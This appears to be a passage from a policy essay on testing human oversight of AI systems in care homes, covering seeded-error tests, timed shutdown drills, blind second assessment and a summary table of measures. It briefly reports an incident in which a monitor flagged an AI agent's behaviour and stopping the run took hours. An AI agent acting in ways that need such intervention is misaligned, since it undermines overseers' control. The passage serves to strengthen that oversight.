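Rankings or awards based on such small tests would mostly reflect luck. Suppose 100 homes each catch half their errors and take a five-case test. About three will get a perfect score by chance. The same problem applies to individual workers, who would each see only two seeded errors in the test at A. A worker who catches 80% of errors has a 4% chance of missing both. Among ten such workers, there is about a one in three chance that at least one misses both.

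### Timed shutdown drills

Catching errors is of limited use if staff can't stop a system that keeps making them. A home may go years without having to suspend a system, so it will probably have no record of how long a suspension takes.

Written procedures don't establish how long an AI system takes to stop, which has to be measured directly. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, sets out a detailed protocol for stopping a system safely, in which a responsible person has to authorise the restart. But Ahn has not built it and gives no verified stopping time.

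Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which most of the delay came after human review began. The company's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff ended the run two and a half hours after that. If OpenAI had reported only the time from alert to review, its oversight would have seemed almost instant.

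A care home's drill should therefore continue until the system has stopped and other care has begun. Suppose the two invented homes have the same written shutdown procedure, and a tester phones the night worker at each at 03:00 to say that the bed sensors have become unreliable and must be switched off. At A, the worker finds the instructions and could switch the sensors off by 03:06, and staff have checked on all 60 residents in person by 03:40. At B, the worker doesn't have the password, and the manager doesn't answer her phone until 06:50.

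The night worker should stop just before the final click, so that the test doesn't interrupt residents' monitoring. The home can test the final click on a sensor in an empty room, and should confirm that the readings stop. It should also hold drills that start with a resident asking for a camera to be turned off, since that request may pass through different staff.

Drills have the same sample-size problem as seeded errors. Four successes in four drills are compatible with a true success rate of only 40%. Drills also can't show whether staff would recognise the need to stop, because the tester tells them to. But one failed drill can expose a missing password, which the home can fix the same day.

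### Blind second assessment

Seeded errors test staff on selected cases. To check how staff handle ordinary cases, a home can ask a second assessor to judge a random sample without seeing the software's output or the first worker's decision.

The usual summary is the share of cases in which the two people agree, which needs to be compared with a benchmark. A second assessor who was always right would agree with about 96% of final decisions at invented home A and 82% at invented home B. Home B's figure is lower than the 90% that would result from accepting every recommendation.

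Real assessors make mistakes. If every decision is yes or no, and the second assessor is right 90% of the time with errors unrelated to those of the staff, agreement falls to about 87% at A and 76% at B, compared with 82% for accepting everything. The homes stay in the same order, but the gap between them is smaller. A third person should examine the disagreements, because otherwise the home will be tempted to assume the more senior of the two was right.

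Agreement can also be misleadingly high when everyone relies on the same bad information. If a faulty sensor recorded that a resident slept all night, the software may rate him as well rested, and the care worker and the second assessor may both agree. The second assessor should therefore see the resident, or speak to someone who did, in at least some cases. She should also come from another home if possible, because colleagues share habits.

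### Objections to direct tests

Fake alerts take staff away from residents. A care worker may have to walk the length of a building to check one, whereas an airport screener can dismiss a false image in seconds. Twenty fake alerts a month at three minutes each would use only an hour of staff time, but one of them might come while another resident was on the floor. Xie and colleagues describe extra checking and alerts that need no action as burdens on hospital nurses, and fake alerts would create more of both.

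This objection seems decisive against faking falls on a working ward. It is much weaker against tests that use closed records, because the home can schedule cover for the ten hours of staff time they take. However, these tests are less realistic. A worker reviewing 20 cases in a quiet office has no call bells to answer, so the test measures what she can do, which may differ from what she does at three in the morning. Research on AI oversight has a similar weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks.

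Staff may also learn to recognise a certain kind of odd recommendation as planted, and look for those instead of real errors. It helps to use real past mistakes, change the cases each time, and have a second person check for giveaways before the test. Afterwards, the tester can ask staff which cases they thought were planted. If seven of A's 20 seeded errors looked fake and staff caught all seven, they caught nine of the 13 convincing ones, a rate of 69% compared with 80% for all 20.

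Even so, people who suspect a test probably try harder, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. B's staff caught 10% under conditions that should have raised their score, so there is little reason to expect them to do better on a busy night.

Staff may feel trapped, especially if they learn of the test only when a manager confronts them with their result. A home can reduce this by telling everyone that tests happen, letting staff see their own results, and showing managers only the total. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research in which feedback improved motivation and performance. Care workers otherwise rarely find out whether they were right. Airports go further and send individual screeners for retraining. That is defensible when a screener has seen hundreds of false images, but a care worker tested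 on only two seeded errors could be sent for retraining because of bad luck.

A poor score may not be the workers' fault. Xie and colleagues found that nurses' digital skills could not make up for inadequate staffing, poor usability, weak training or unclear accountability. B could check this by running its test twice with different cases, first with three minutes per case and then with the 72 seconds its schedule allows. If staff catch most errors in the first test but few in the second, the home needs more staff hours rather than more training.

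Campbell's law applies to the tests too. If a home's funding depended on its seeded-error score, its manager would have good reason to choose easy errors or share the answers. Somebody outside the home should choose the cases, and regulators should be cautious about attaching large rewards to the results. The results are likely to stay reliable for longer if the home uses the test mainly to find its own weaknesses.

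### Reading the measures together

A home needs both direct tests and counts because the tests happen a few times a year, while the counts accumulate every day. The counts are most useful for disproving reassuring claims, and each needs to be checked against a second source that doesn't share its weaknesses.

| Measure | What it can rule out | What it cannot show | Second source to read beside it |
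|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | That staff reviewed every output properly, if the hours available were too few | Whether they looked at the part that was wrong | Seeded-error test, with staff schedules |
| Overrides | That staff catch most errors, if the rate is far below the system's error rate | Whether they rejected the right outputs | Blind second assessment of accepted and rejected outputs |
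| Documented human assessments | That every case has recorded reasons, if some are blank or identical | Whether the reasons led to the decision, or the assessor could change it | Views recorded before the output appeared, and the rules on changing results |
| Pauses | That nobody wants the system off, if residents pause it for privacy | Why other residents never pause it | Offers of a pause, and timed drills |
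| Complaints | That nothing has gone wrong, if the home upholds any | How much harm never reached the register | Test complaints, and review of decisions nobody contested |
| Audit completeness | That the other counts cover everything, if many events left no record | Whether the entries are true, or why someone opened the data | Device counters, hospital claims and interviews |
| Dignity survey | That every resident feels respected, if some say they don't | Whether the system is the cause, or how residents who can't answer feel | Trained observers, camera and consent records, and homes without the system |
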